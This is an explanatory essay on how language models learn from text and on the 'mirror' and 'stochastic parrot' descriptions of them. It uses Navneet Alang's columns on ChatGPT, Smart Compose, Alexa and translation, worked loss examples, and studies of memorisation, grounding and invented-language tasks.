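# Navneet Alang on language models, human language and the self

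## Who Navneet Alang is and how language models learn from human text

Navneet Alang is a Toronto writer on technology and culture. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, he has also written about large language models, the systems behind such chatbots. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer as an assistant.

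Two descriptions of language models recur in arguments about what they are. In one, a model is a mirror whose output chiefly reflects patterns in what people have written. In the other, which the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues put forward in 2021, a model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches word forms together by probability, without reference to meaning. Both descriptions depend on how a model learns from text, and the core of that process is simple enough to work through by hand in a small example.

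### Alang's published work

Alang was for some years the technology columnist at The Week, a news magazine. He wrote there about calendar apps, Apple's laptops, grief on social media, and the harm to privacy from surveillance during the coronavirus pandemic, among other subjects. LowestRates.ca, a Canadian price-comparison site that lists him among its writers, also credits him with work in the Globe and Mail, the Atlantic and the New Republic. York University lists further work in New York Magazine, The Walrus, and the food publications Eater and Bon Appétit.

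On 28 January 2023, the Toronto Star published Alang's *The fight over the future of AI*, a column about ChatGPT and the future of web search. He was credited as a freelance contributing technology columnist. York's undated alumni page lists him as a team editor at the same paper.

One of Alang's columns for The Week, "Google wants to finish your sentences. That's a problem", came close to the subject of language models before most readers had heard of them. Alang objected to Google adding Smart Compose, which suggests the rest of a phrase as the user types, to its word processor. Developers train almost every large language model on the same task of guessing the next few words. In the Star column, Alang puts the word "trained" in quotation marks in a passage on why ChatGPT gets facts wrong.

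### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The usual way to make them is byte-pair encoding, which Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate in *Large Language Models* with the string "abcababc". The most common pair of neighbours is "ab", so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, "d", giving "dcddc". The most common pair is now "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". On large collections of English text, the same procedure turns roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of 10,000 tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

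At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses an example where the right continuation is "Berlin". A good model should make "Berlin" the most probable token, "Bonn" much less probable and "Paris" even less probable. Bonn was West Germany's capital, so plenty of older text names it in that role, which raises its probability.

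The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens in order, and the vertical bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence. The model supplies the probabilities on the right-hand side.

To find good numbers, developers run the model over text in which the next token is already there to check against. The penalty at each position is the loss:

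loss = −log p(actual next token)

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the figure laboratories report is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual token, averaged over the tokens. Engineers call this average the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. The loss for a token is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the losses along a text add up to the negative logarithm of the whole text's probability. Lowering the loss therefore makes the training text as a whole more probable under the model.

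### A worked example

Suppose a model allows only three continuations of "the cat sat on the". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Probability | Loss (−ln p) | Expected count in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.51 | 600 |
| sofa | 0.3 | 1.20 | 300 |
| moon | 0.1 | 2.30 | 100 |

The loss is small if the training text continues with "mat" and more than four times as large if it continues with "moon". In either case, the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the token that appeared somewhat more probable next time. The procedure doesn't have to mark the other words as wrong, because the three probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the probability of "sofa" lowers the combined probability of "mat" and "moon". *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes this point about vocabularies of any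 size.

Suppose the training data contain thousands of sentences with this opening, and 60 percent of them end in "mat", 30 percent in "sofa" and 10 percent in "moon". The model in the table then has an average loss of 0.90. A more confident model, which gives "mat" a probability of 0.9 and the other two words 0.05 each, has a lower loss when the word is "mat" (0.11 instead of 0.51), but its loss is 3.00 whenever the word is not "mat", and its average is 1.26. The lowest possible average is 0.90, which a model reaches only when its probabilities equal the proportions in the text, so this is where training would settle. In this precise sense, a language model is a statistical reflection of the text it learned from.

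The remaining 0.90 is no fault in the model. People finish the sentence in different ways, and no predictor can remove that variety. Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, gives the formula that researchers have fitted to real training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. Bigger models and more data shrink the last two terms but not E, the entropy of natural text.

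To produce text, a program must choose a token from the list of probabilities. It could always take the most likely one, and the cat would sit on the mat every time. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) notes that this choice has the lowest chance of error if the probabilities are good estimates. Chatbots commonly sample instead, which means they draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the cat sits on the moon in about one run in ten. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. If a full stop has a probability of 0.5 after "mat", the probability of "mat" followed by a full stop is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

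### Where "a statistical reflection of text" falls short

The phrase describes the training objective well, but it is less accurate for the assistant people talk to, partly because developers select the training text. Baptista and colleagues define the ideal target as all the text on Earth, online and on paper, and explain how far practice is from it. Developers of several commercial models filter out harmful material, copyrighted content, duplicates and outliers. They also train repeatedly with different balances of prose, code and mathematics to raise scores on particular tests. Many companies don't disclose the details.

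The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes them. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe building a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of about 9 trillion. They sorted web pages into 24 topics, trained many tiny models on different mixtures, and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on a set of test tasks. The mixture they chose had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within a topic, they repeated the pages that a quality classifier rated highly and dropped the ones it rated poorly. In one example they plot, the mix omits the bottom 40 percent of pages and includes the top 5 percent seven times.

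A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens followed. Well over half of those tokens were synthetic mathematics problems, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning, much of it from other language models. This stage made up under 2 percent of the total, but it came late and was meant to strengthen particular skills. Olmo 3 reflects a collection that engineers weighted toward the abilities they wanted, and some of that collection had no human writer.

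A language model can produce sentences it has not stored, though "reflection" can also suggest that it only hands back stored ones. The invented model above can produce "the cat sat on the moon, sighing" whether or not anybody ever wrote that. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) studied real models, separating what a model holds about its particular training data from what it has learned about the process that generates such data. They trained hundreds of models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and estimated a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. As the amount of training data grew, the models memorised more until they reached that capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised less of the particular data as they began to generalise.

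If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for models much larger than those Morris and colleagues tested, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 could store roughly 115 billion bits. The institute trained it on some 5.5 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit, the information in a single coin toss, for every 48 tokens. That is too little to store all the training data, but the model can still memorise parts of it. Su lists the exposure of memorised private or copyrighted material among the field's open problems.

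Language models have also become better at predicting text they were not trained on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability the models gave the correct token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent. Unseen files are partly familiar because programmers reuse a lot of one another's code, but a model that only looked up old lines would still predict new ones poorly.

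Language models depart most from the original text in later training. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons step by step before it answers, went through three further stages. The institute first trained it on example answers, which is still next-token prediction, but on text that developers picked as a pattern to follow. It then trained the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Finally, it gave the model tasks with a reward for success, many of them in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The model gets the reward for a correct proof or a working program whether or not it resembles anything in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each stage.

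Many developers also use human judgements, and Su sets out how. People compare two answers, y and y′, to the same prompt x, and a second model learns a score r such that

P(y preferred to y′) = e^r(x,y) / (e^r(x,y) + e^r(x,y′))

With scores of 2 and 1, for instance, the formula predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If the people comparing answers preferred odd stories, the invented model might end up giving "moon" a probability of 0.5, even though its original training data had not changed. Its probabilities would no longer match how often people write a thing, because they would also depend on what people approve of. But the procedure penalizes the model for straying too far from its earlier version, so the patterns it learned from the training data persist.

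The effect of the later training stages is hard to measure from outside, but Ivanov estimates it for models whose parameters anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov compared reasoning models whose underlying text predictors were equally good and found that the newer ones still scored higher on an index that combines many ability tests. Their scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75). On that estimate, a good deal of recent progress came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

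## What Alang's available writing says about chatbots, originality and the self

Alang writes little about how developers train language models and much more about how people use the resulting products. Of the six texts discussed here, only the Toronto Star column of January 2023 is about ChatGPT. Two columns for The Week deal with machine translation and Google's Smart Compose. Two essays from 2016 deal with digital assistants and Twitter, and another describes an exchange with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Alang has written other pieces about AI, including an essay for The Walrus not covered here, so these six texts can't represent his views as a whole.

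### ChatGPT in January 2023

Alang begins the Star column by saying that Google's search engine once "felt like magic" but now often returns a page of "sludge" and advertisements. Microsoft was reportedly investing US$10 billion in OpenAI, and Alang thought this was a serious threat to Google because a chatbot can combine information into an answer instead of returning a list of links.

Alang's main claim is that ChatGPT "may in fact be both underappreciated and overhyped at the same time". He considers it "not even close to being truly intelligent" and troubling "in about a hundred ways", but he still expects it to be revolutionary because AI automates some parts of human thinking, which he lists as "simple analysis, synthesis, aggregation".

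The two halves of this claim are compatible because "overhyped" is about how intelligent the system is, and "underappreciated" is about how much it will change. Spreadsheets, for example, changed accounting without having any intelligence. For both halves to be true of ChatGPT, much ordinary work has to consist of tasks that a machine can do without being truly intelligent. Alang doesn't argue for this directly, but his examples from Microsoft's plans for Office make it plausible. In them, PowerPoint builds a presentation from a set of notes, and Excel sorts data by year and then by revenue.

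The claim is weaker on intelligence, because Alang never says what true intelligence would be. A critic could reply that analysis and synthesis are a large part of what people mean by intelligence, so a machine that does them well must be at least partly intelligent. Without a definition, it is hard to say what result would prove either Alang or the critic wrong. The word "simple" also dates from January 2023, before reasoning models such as Olmo 3 Think.

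Alang's evidence is a handful of trials. He found that OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, made a "quite good" Impressionist painting of Toronto's skyline. He says ChatGPT showed "reasonable competency" in writing an essay on the history of Chinese restaurants in Canada, tidying the code of a simple app and writing a poem in the style of Shakespeare. When he asked it about the ills of English colonialism, it gave several paragraphs on exploitation, prejudice and the extraction of wealth, an answer he judged "remarkably complete".

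He was qualified to judge that answer because he had written about British colonial education in India some years before. But the question was easy for a system that learns from text. Historians have written extensively about the harms of English colonialism, and the question was only about those harms, so ChatGPT didn't have to weigh a disputed point or find an obscure fact. The answer is fair evidence that ChatGPT could aggregate what many people had already written, but it shows little about how ChatGPT would do on a subject with few sources.

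Alang discusses errors separately and doesn't report any in the colonialism answer. He writes that ChatGPT can produce incorrect information in an authoritative tone because it is "trained" on existing data. This is correct but incomplete. A model can pick up false statements from its training data, but it can also go wrong because of statements that were true when people wrote them, such as the older ones about Bonn. The same training that leads to these errors also produced the answer that impressed Alang.

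Alang mentions authorship and copyright only briefly, writing that ChatGPT has complicated both and that OpenAI's staff either didn't care enough to consider such issues or thought they were "beneath them". He doesn't say who the author of a chatbot's poem is, or whether the poem is original. He discusses originality more in his earlier columns for The Week, though those are about older software.

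### Suggestions and sameness

Google (2019) announced a test version of Smart Compose for its word processor in November, promising that it would save time "by cutting back on repetitive writing". Alang responded in The Week with *Google wants to finish your sentences. That's a problem*. He admits to using the feature constantly in Gmail, where it suggests "forward to it" after "looking". It depresses him because it works so well, and he worries that everybody will end up writing the same way.

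Alang concedes that the web is full of small communities with their own vocabulary, and he cites the linguist Gretchen McCullough on the inventive language that people have developed online. But he thinks the web has also spread sameness. For example, relatives in India now use the same slang he does. He thinks Smart Compose adds to this sameness because Google designed it to make writing faster and simpler.

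Alang explains the danger with a distinction from the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. Centripetal forces, such as powerful institutions, pull a language toward one standard, while centrifugal forces, such as folk culture and marginalised voices, split it into many varieties. Alang counts algorithms as centripetal because machine learning "works by taking what exists and then suggesting it back to you", which he calls a feedback loop.

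The invented model that completes "the cat sat on the" can illustrate such a loop. Suppose a writing tool always suggests the most common word, "mat", and half the writers accept it while the rest write what they would have written anyway. The share of "mat" rises from 60 to 80 percent, and the share of "moon" falls from 10 to 5 percent. If people then take their habits from this new text, and the tool learns from it too, a second round raises "mat" to 90 percent.

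Now suppose the tool draws its suggestions at random in the proportions it learned. Half the writers still accept its suggestions, but on average the shares stay the same. Learning from existing text therefore produces sameness only if the tool also favours what is already common, and its designers decide whether it does. This makes Alang's remark that "algorithms tend toward sameness" too general, although it supports his complaint about a product built for speed and simplicity.

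Alang's argument also holds better for short phrases than for longer passages. He writes that an algorithm of this kind will "inevitably" suggest phrasing that other people already use. That is close to true of "forward to it", but less true of the new sentences a language model can produce. He doesn't consider those in the column, which focuses on a tool that finishes phrases.

Alang comes to the mild conclusion that Google can't ruin the language by itself and that people can go along with Smart Compose's suggestions or resist them. He never calls the software a mirror, though a reader might infer the comparison from the line about suggesting "what exists". His own concern is that Smart Compose may change how its users write, whereas a mirror doesn't change the person looking into it.

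### Art, translation and meaning

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their software could translate Chinese news into English as accurately as a person. Alang wrote about the announcement in *Microsoft's translation treason*, published in The Week. The title comes from a professor who once told him that all translation is treason, because some meaning is always lost. Alang was impressed by the speed of progress but cautious about the test, which used only news stories. He thought it unlikely that AI would translate poetry soon, "if ever". In the Star column nearly five years later, he briefly complimented ChatGPT's Shakespearean verse. Writing a pastiche is a different task from translating a poem, but what he took for granted had clearly changed.

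The translation column also has Alang's most direct remarks on originality, all of which he qualifies with "perhaps" and "maybe". He suggests that AI might force people to accept that the meaning they find in art "isn't inherent, but contextual", something they create by inventing patterns. It might even free them from the idea that art is "the product of a brilliant artist". A work would then be an arrangement that helps its audience see things in a new way.

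The idea seems to clash with the later column on Smart Compose, because if the artist's brilliance matters so little, it's unclear why anyone should mind a machine finishing people's sentences. The two can be reconciled, though Alang doesn't do it. An arrangement that shows people something new has to differ from what they already know, and software that steers everyone toward the usual phrase makes such arrangements rarer. On this reading, people lose variety, and the loss would be the same whether a person or a machine did the writing.

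Alang's remarks on meaning concern readers, translators and audiences. In the texts discussed here, he doesn't address whether a language model means anything by its words, or whether those words connect to the things they name. In the Star column, he credits ChatGPT with a "capability to understand normal human speech" but also says it is nowhere near true intelligence. He seems to use "understand" the way people do when they say a phone menu understands spoken commands. He gives no argument about whether language models understand language, so these texts don't place him on either side of that debate.

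### The assistant that keeps a person company

Alang wrote about attachment to machines well before ChatGPT. In "Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?", which The New Republic published on 26 May 2016, he starts with how people caress their phones. Google, Microsoft and smaller firms wanted to replace the phone with a digital personality that would follow its owner from device to device. Their motives were commercial, since Apple was taking 94 percent of mobile phone profits, by Alang's figure, and a successful assistant could break Apple's hold on the market.

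Alang argues that these companies wanted customers to form a personal relationship with the assistant because that would bring in data. Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana already told jokes, and he observes that people more easily forget a company is collecting data on them "when it's making you laugh". He also expected the assistant to be harder to leave than a phone, because someone can throw a phone into a lake but will still find the assistant running on every device at home. He thinks science fiction is wrong to picture an oppressive computer, because people invite the technology in and work out the consequences later.

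Alang's essay on Alexa describes his own experience of such an attachment. Michael Sacasas quotes from it in *The Consolations of a Technologically Re-enchanted World*, a post on his blog The Frailest Thing. Alang was travelling in an unfamiliar city and asked Alexa about the weather. It forecast rain, he thanked it without knowing why, and it replied, "No problem." He felt "a little jolt of pleasure" and, for a moment, less lonely. He suggests this was because he had been mostly alone for two weeks. The reply, he writes, was "close enough to the outline of human communication" to bring relief.

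This is only one man's report of one exchange, but it shows how little Alexa had to say. Two polite words were enough, and Alang doesn't suggest that Alexa felt anything or knew who he was.

He then turns to apps where people publish secrets anonymously and suggests, more generally, that digital technologies work best as "a canvas for our desires". He argues that someone who posts a confession or a flattering photograph may be trying to invent a better audience rather than a better self. This audience is "an ideal Other" who responds with complete empathy to the person's struggle to become themselves.

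Alang developed the same idea for Twitter in "Auto Format", an October 2016 essay reprinted in Real Life's *Special Issues 2016* (2017). Real Life was an online magazine about living with technology. He describes the followers a user imagines as "a sort of perfect Other" and compares them with the sympathetic reader for whom Virginia Woolf seems to have written her diaries. But because this audience is blank, it can also become disapproving. Users watch their tone, and over the years they come to see ordinary events as material for a tweet.

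Twitter rewards quips and Instagram rewards beauty, so their users learn to supply them. Alang compares this to Thomas Macaulay's plan for British schooling in nineteenth-century India, which aimed to produce Indians who would willingly take on English values. He writes in the essay that the idealised audience is something "you forever create and that creates you at the same time".

Sacasas gives the Alexa essay a religious reading. In The Frailest Thing, he proposes that people seek the ideal Other to receive back "a more coherent version of ourselves", as they might from a confessor or a therapist, though he wonders whether he presses this point too far. He adds that an earlier age would have seen the longing as religious, and quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought such longing "the truest index of our real situation". The passages he quotes from Alang describe a fantasy of perfect sympathy and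 don't mention God or the soul. "Auto Format" explains a similar wish through psychology and the power of the platforms.

### Reflecting a user and reflecting a culture

Alang's texts contain two different ideas, that a chatbot is a canvas for the user's desires and that it reflects what everyone has written. His pleasure in "No problem" fits the first idea because it came from his own situation. The same two words might have meant nothing to him had he been at home among friends. ChatGPT's answer on colonialism fits the second because its content came from what people had written about the subject. Another user who typed the same question would have received much the same list of harms, but different training data could have changed the answer.

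A chatbot's predictions depend on the whole conversation so far, including what the user has typed. A lonely person who writes about loneliness will therefore get a reply shaped both by their own words and by the many people whose writing the model learned from.

Alang doesn't make this connection in the Star column. He treats ChatGPT there as a rival to search and an aid to office work, and doesn't mention loneliness, confession or the ideal Other. A reader can apply the earlier essays to chatbots, but only imperfectly. The perfect audience of "Auto Format" is imaginary and can be perfectly sympathetic because it never has to answer, whereas a chatbot replies in words the user didn't choose and may not want to hear.

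## Whether language models are better described as mirrors or as parrots

Writers who call a language model a mirror are mostly making a point about people, whose language it reflects. Bender and her co-authors used the parrot to describe the model itself, which they think produces language without meaning anything by it. Both descriptions could therefore be true, though they conflict on some points.

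### The mirror

The philosopher Shannon Vallor develops the mirror description at book length in *The AI Mirror* (2024). A bathroom mirror shows a face, but there is no second face behind the glass. Vallor argues that AI systems likewise show human intelligence, as recorded in data, without having minds of their own. The data come from the past, so she worries that societies looking to these systems for guidance will repeat old patterns when they need to change.

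In *Forget the ChatGPT 'doom-hype cycle'*, Brendan O'Connor (2023), a linguistic anthropologist at Arizona State University, uses the same comparison to make a point about ordinary speech. He starts from an argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky and colleagues that chatbots can describe and predict but not explain. Children produce forms they have never heard, so imitation can't be the source of human language. In Chomsky's view, people can generate an unlimited number of new phrases, and chatbots make up for lacking this ability with huge amounts of input.

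O'Connor accepts that people have this capacity but says they seldom use it. He repeats his father's sayings to his daughter, presidents deliver speeches that other people wrote, and therapists talk to clients the way their teachers taught them. He borrows from Bakhtin the idea that words "taste" of the places where speakers met them. A chatbot trained on such speech shows people how much of it was already second-hand.

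His evidence is a set of examples, and its strength depends on the length of the passage. People often reuse short phrases. But a writer with only three plausible words for each of twenty positions could write about 3.5 billion different sentences, so a long sentence can easily be new even when every phrase in it is familiar.

O'Connor and Alang both describe the unease of watching an email program finish their sentences, and both use Bakhtin's ideas to explain it. Alang fears that the software will make people's writing more alike, whereas O'Connor thinks people were never as original as they supposed.

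### The parrot

The parrot metaphor comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper largely about the drawbacks of making language models bigger. Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether the models could be too big, when the largest they listed had 1.6 trillion parameters. They cited an estimate that training one model, with an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure was unusually high, since training a well-known smaller model once took roughly the energy of a flight across the United States. They also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to bear the climate damage from English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

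Their second concern was bias. Young people and people in rich countries write more of the web than others do, and filtering narrows a collection of web text further, so even a very large collection can be less representative than it looks. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as developers could document. A model that understood every word it produced could still be expensive and biased, so these arguments don't depend on the parrot comparison. The argument about bias also fits the mirror description well, because a model can reflect only people who left text for it to learn from.

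The phrase appears later in the paper. Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, reprints the passage and corrects misreadings of it. The passage describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has observed, using probabilities but no reference to meaning. The model produces text without any intention to communicate and without a model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Readers supply any meaning they find in the text.

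Bender objects to two common versions of her claim. She has never said that "AI" is a stochastic parrot, because she rejects "AI" as a name for any technology. She also objects to the word "just" in "just a stochastic parrot", because it suggests that she has placed the model low on a scale of ability. She adds that she and her colleagues wrote the paper in the autumn of 2020, when people mostly used language models for purposes other than producing text. She keeps her central claim, and in the same piece still describes these models as systems that track which bits of words tend to occur together.

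The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio went through the passage line by line in October 2026 and found some lines easier to defend than others. Salvaggio (2026) admits there is an easy rebuttal to the claim that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, since much of the web consists of people doing exactly that, but replies that the data preserve the form of such exchanges and not the intent behind them. Salvaggio had the most trouble defending the claim about the reader's state of mind, because developers use human feedback to fit a model's answers to an imagined reader. The worry is fair, since a score that predicts which of two answers people will prefer is a crude model of readers.

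### Whether words need grounding

The parrot passage builds on a thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) retell in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. A highly intelligent octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and then impersonates one of the two. It can keep up a plausible social exchange, but it fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it cannot observe. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions behind them. The octopus has only the expressions, so by this definition it has no access to meaning, however well it predicts.

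As Freire and colleagues point out, the argument works only if meaning depends on something outside language. According to distributional semantics, a word's meaning lies instead in its relations to the other words it occurs with. The invented counts below show how often "mat", "sofa" and "moon" follow three openings in a small collection of text.

| Word | "sat on the" | "vacuumed the" | "orbits the" |
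|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| sofa | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| moon | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Each row is a list of numbers, or vector. A common measure of how alike two words are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 0.99 for "mat" and "sofa" and 0.15 for "mat" and "moon", so the counts alone place "mat" close to "sofa" and far from "moon". Language models learn their vectors during training instead of counting, and those vectors contain many more numbers, but they also depend on which words appear near each other. A supporter of distributional semantics would say that a large enough table captures what "moon" means. Bender and Koller could answer that nothing in the table connects the word to the moon itself.

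A related theory, conceptual role semantics, holds that a concept's meaning lies in the inferences it supports. If something is a dog, for instance, we can infer that it is an animal. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have applied this theory to language models. Freire and colleagues doubt that it fits, because the patterns inside a model don't resemble the processing the theory describes.

Other evidence comes from inside the models. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered this representation. Others have found that a language model's internal states encode the locations of places and the dates of events.

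Freire and colleagues accept these findings but deny that they settle whether a model understands anything. They note that researchers can sometimes extract information from a model that the model doesn't itself use. That objection has little force against the Othello experiment, where altering the representation changed the model's output. They also argue that models acquire their representations by predicting text, not by acting in the world or taking part in social life. Even an accurate map inside a model will not persuade people who think meaning depends on such activity. Their disagreement is about what "meaning" should cover, so further experiments on the insides of models are unlikely to end it.

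Salvaggio gives the example of a chatbot that can check a live train timetable and report whether a train has left. Salvaggio thinks this access makes the chatbot more useful but changes little about meaning, because the state of the train still reaches the model as text. Yet a passenger who checks the same timetable at home also learns about the train through text. The passenger has stood on platforms and missed trains, and those who think words need grounding have to explain why that experience makes the difference.

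### A test with invented languages

Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether a model follows the meaning of a sentence or only continues familiar sequences. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by describing invented languages to models in plain English, without sample output, and choosing rules whose correct results would look very unlike ordinary text. For each task, they collected 50 outputs each from GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 model that had not been trained as an assistant, Qwen3 with its step-by-step reasoning mode, and Qwen3 without it.

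One group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw". In the first task, the models wrote an ordinary story. In the second, the researchers listed the rare pairs in the prompt but still asked for an ordinary English story. In the third, they presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table gives the median share of rare pairs for the three models whose outputs the researchers cleaned of stray text.

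| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The last two columns are far apart for every model except Llama, whereas they would be similar if models merely echoed what was in the prompt. However, the prompts also differed in some other respects. Llama used almost no rare pairs even when asked for the new language, and its results there were not reliably different from those in the second task.

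In another group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant extra verb beside each main verb, marked with the ending "-qw". One version of the instructions also specified that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. In this version, the cosine similarity between the paired verbs was lower for all five models. Related words usually occur near each other in English, so the models were following an instruction that went against a strong pattern in their training data.

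The hardest tasks required translation between two invented systems. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system but the future tense in the second, where "-jx" marked the past, so copying an ending changed the tense. With about 15 such constraints, all five models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. A harder version had about 17 constraints and an answer that shared no characters with the prompt. Median similarity to the answer, where 1 is the best score, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally gave the exact answer in the translation tasks.

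The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated passages. An exact translation under so many constraints is also very hard to produce by chance.

The researchers conclude that surface patterns can't explain everything these models do, but they don't claim that the models have human-like understanding. They say they tested a view that people often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply. Their results also bear on the 2021 passage by Bender and colleagues, which describes a system that haphazardly joins sequences it has observed. This is wrong as a general description, because some of the models' correct outputs were sequences they had almost certainly never observed and had put together by following the instructions. The researchers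 did not test for communicative intent, so their results don't challenge what the passage says about it.

Scores fell as the tasks left less room for familiar words and spellings, so ordinary patterns still strongly influenced these models. But all of them are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so their low scores are a poor guide to how those systems would perform.

These results fit Alang's remark that ChatGPT can understand normal speech, if "understand" means responding to the content of an instruction. They don't show that a model connects words to the things they name.

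### Whether a model can produce something new

Both comparisons make originality seem unlikely, because a mirror adds nothing to a face and a parrot repeats what it has heard. An example in O'Connor's essay fits this expectation: the songwriter Colin Meloy of The Decemberists asked ChatGPT for a song in his own style and got one that was uncannily close to the band's work but "remarkably mediocre".

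The exact translations into an invented language don't fit the parrot description, because the model produced text that its training data almost certainly didn't contain. But this originality was narrow, since the researchers had fixed the right answer in advance and the model only had to find it. Writing a story in a new language gave the model more freedom, but the researchers scored the stories by counting rare letter pairs, which doesn't measure how good they were.

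Zimmerman and colleagues remark that a model asked to combine Greek, Latin or French roots will readily coin a believable technical term. They offer this as an anecdote and allow that some of the terms may not be truly new. A defender of the parrot description could add that the roots are old, but people also coin technical terms from old roots, and O'Connor's point about recycled language applies to those terms too.

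It is harder to say whose originality this is. Salvaggio describes a model's message as more or less "a perturbed version of the user's own text", since the prompt starts the process. In the invented-language tests, people devised the rules and the models worked out what followed from them. But an exact translation under so many constraints is much more than a perturbed copy of the instructions. The tests therefore count against the view that a model trained on human writing can only reproduce what that writing contained, though they don't measure how original it can be.

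The models in these tests came after January 2023, when Alang judged ChatGPT "not even close to being truly intelligent", so the results don't show that he was wrong at the time. We also can't assume that his judgement applies to these later models.

Margaret Mitchell, one of Bender's co-authors, has warned that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so wrongly conclude that language models are intelligent. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this warning and replies that it depends on what counts as intelligence, a philosophical question. The warning is useful for a reader impressed by a smooth essay, but it is less relevant to the translation tasks, where the researchers compared each answer with a key and fluency did not affect the result.

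One can still decline to call a language model "intelligent" because it has no body or no intentions of its own. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning models can work through problems without necessarily having a full understanding of the concepts involved, and that they should no longer count as mere stochastic parrots. On that view, a model could solve a new problem even if much of what Bender and colleagues wrote about meaning is right.

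### What fluent text shows about people

O'Connor and Bender and colleagues draw different lessons about people from language models. O'Connor reasons that if a system built from other people's words can sound human, speakers must depend on other people's words more than they like to admit. Bender and colleagues argue that listeners are so used to assuming somebody meant something that they find meaning in text even when nobody meant anything by it.

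Freire and colleagues call what happens to the listener "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Knowing that the other party is a computer may not prevent it. Alang, for example, felt brief relief when Alexa answered "No problem", even though he knew he was talking to a machine. His reaction supports Bender's account of the listener without depending on her account of the model, since the reply would have comforted him in the same way whatever was or wasn't happening inside the device.

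O'Connor's inference is less secure, because two systems can produce the same result in different ways. A calculator and an accountant can reach the same total, but examining the calculator wouldn't show how the accountant thinks. Fluent machine text shows that human writing is regular enough for a program to learn its patterns, but not that people write by following them.

Reused words can also serve a new purpose. When O'Connor repeats his father's saying to his daughter, he has a reason for saying it to her at that moment, and she can ask him what he meant. Salvaggio makes the corresponding point about machines: "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". If this is right, speech is a person's own mostly because the person means it and will answer for it, and much less because the words are new.

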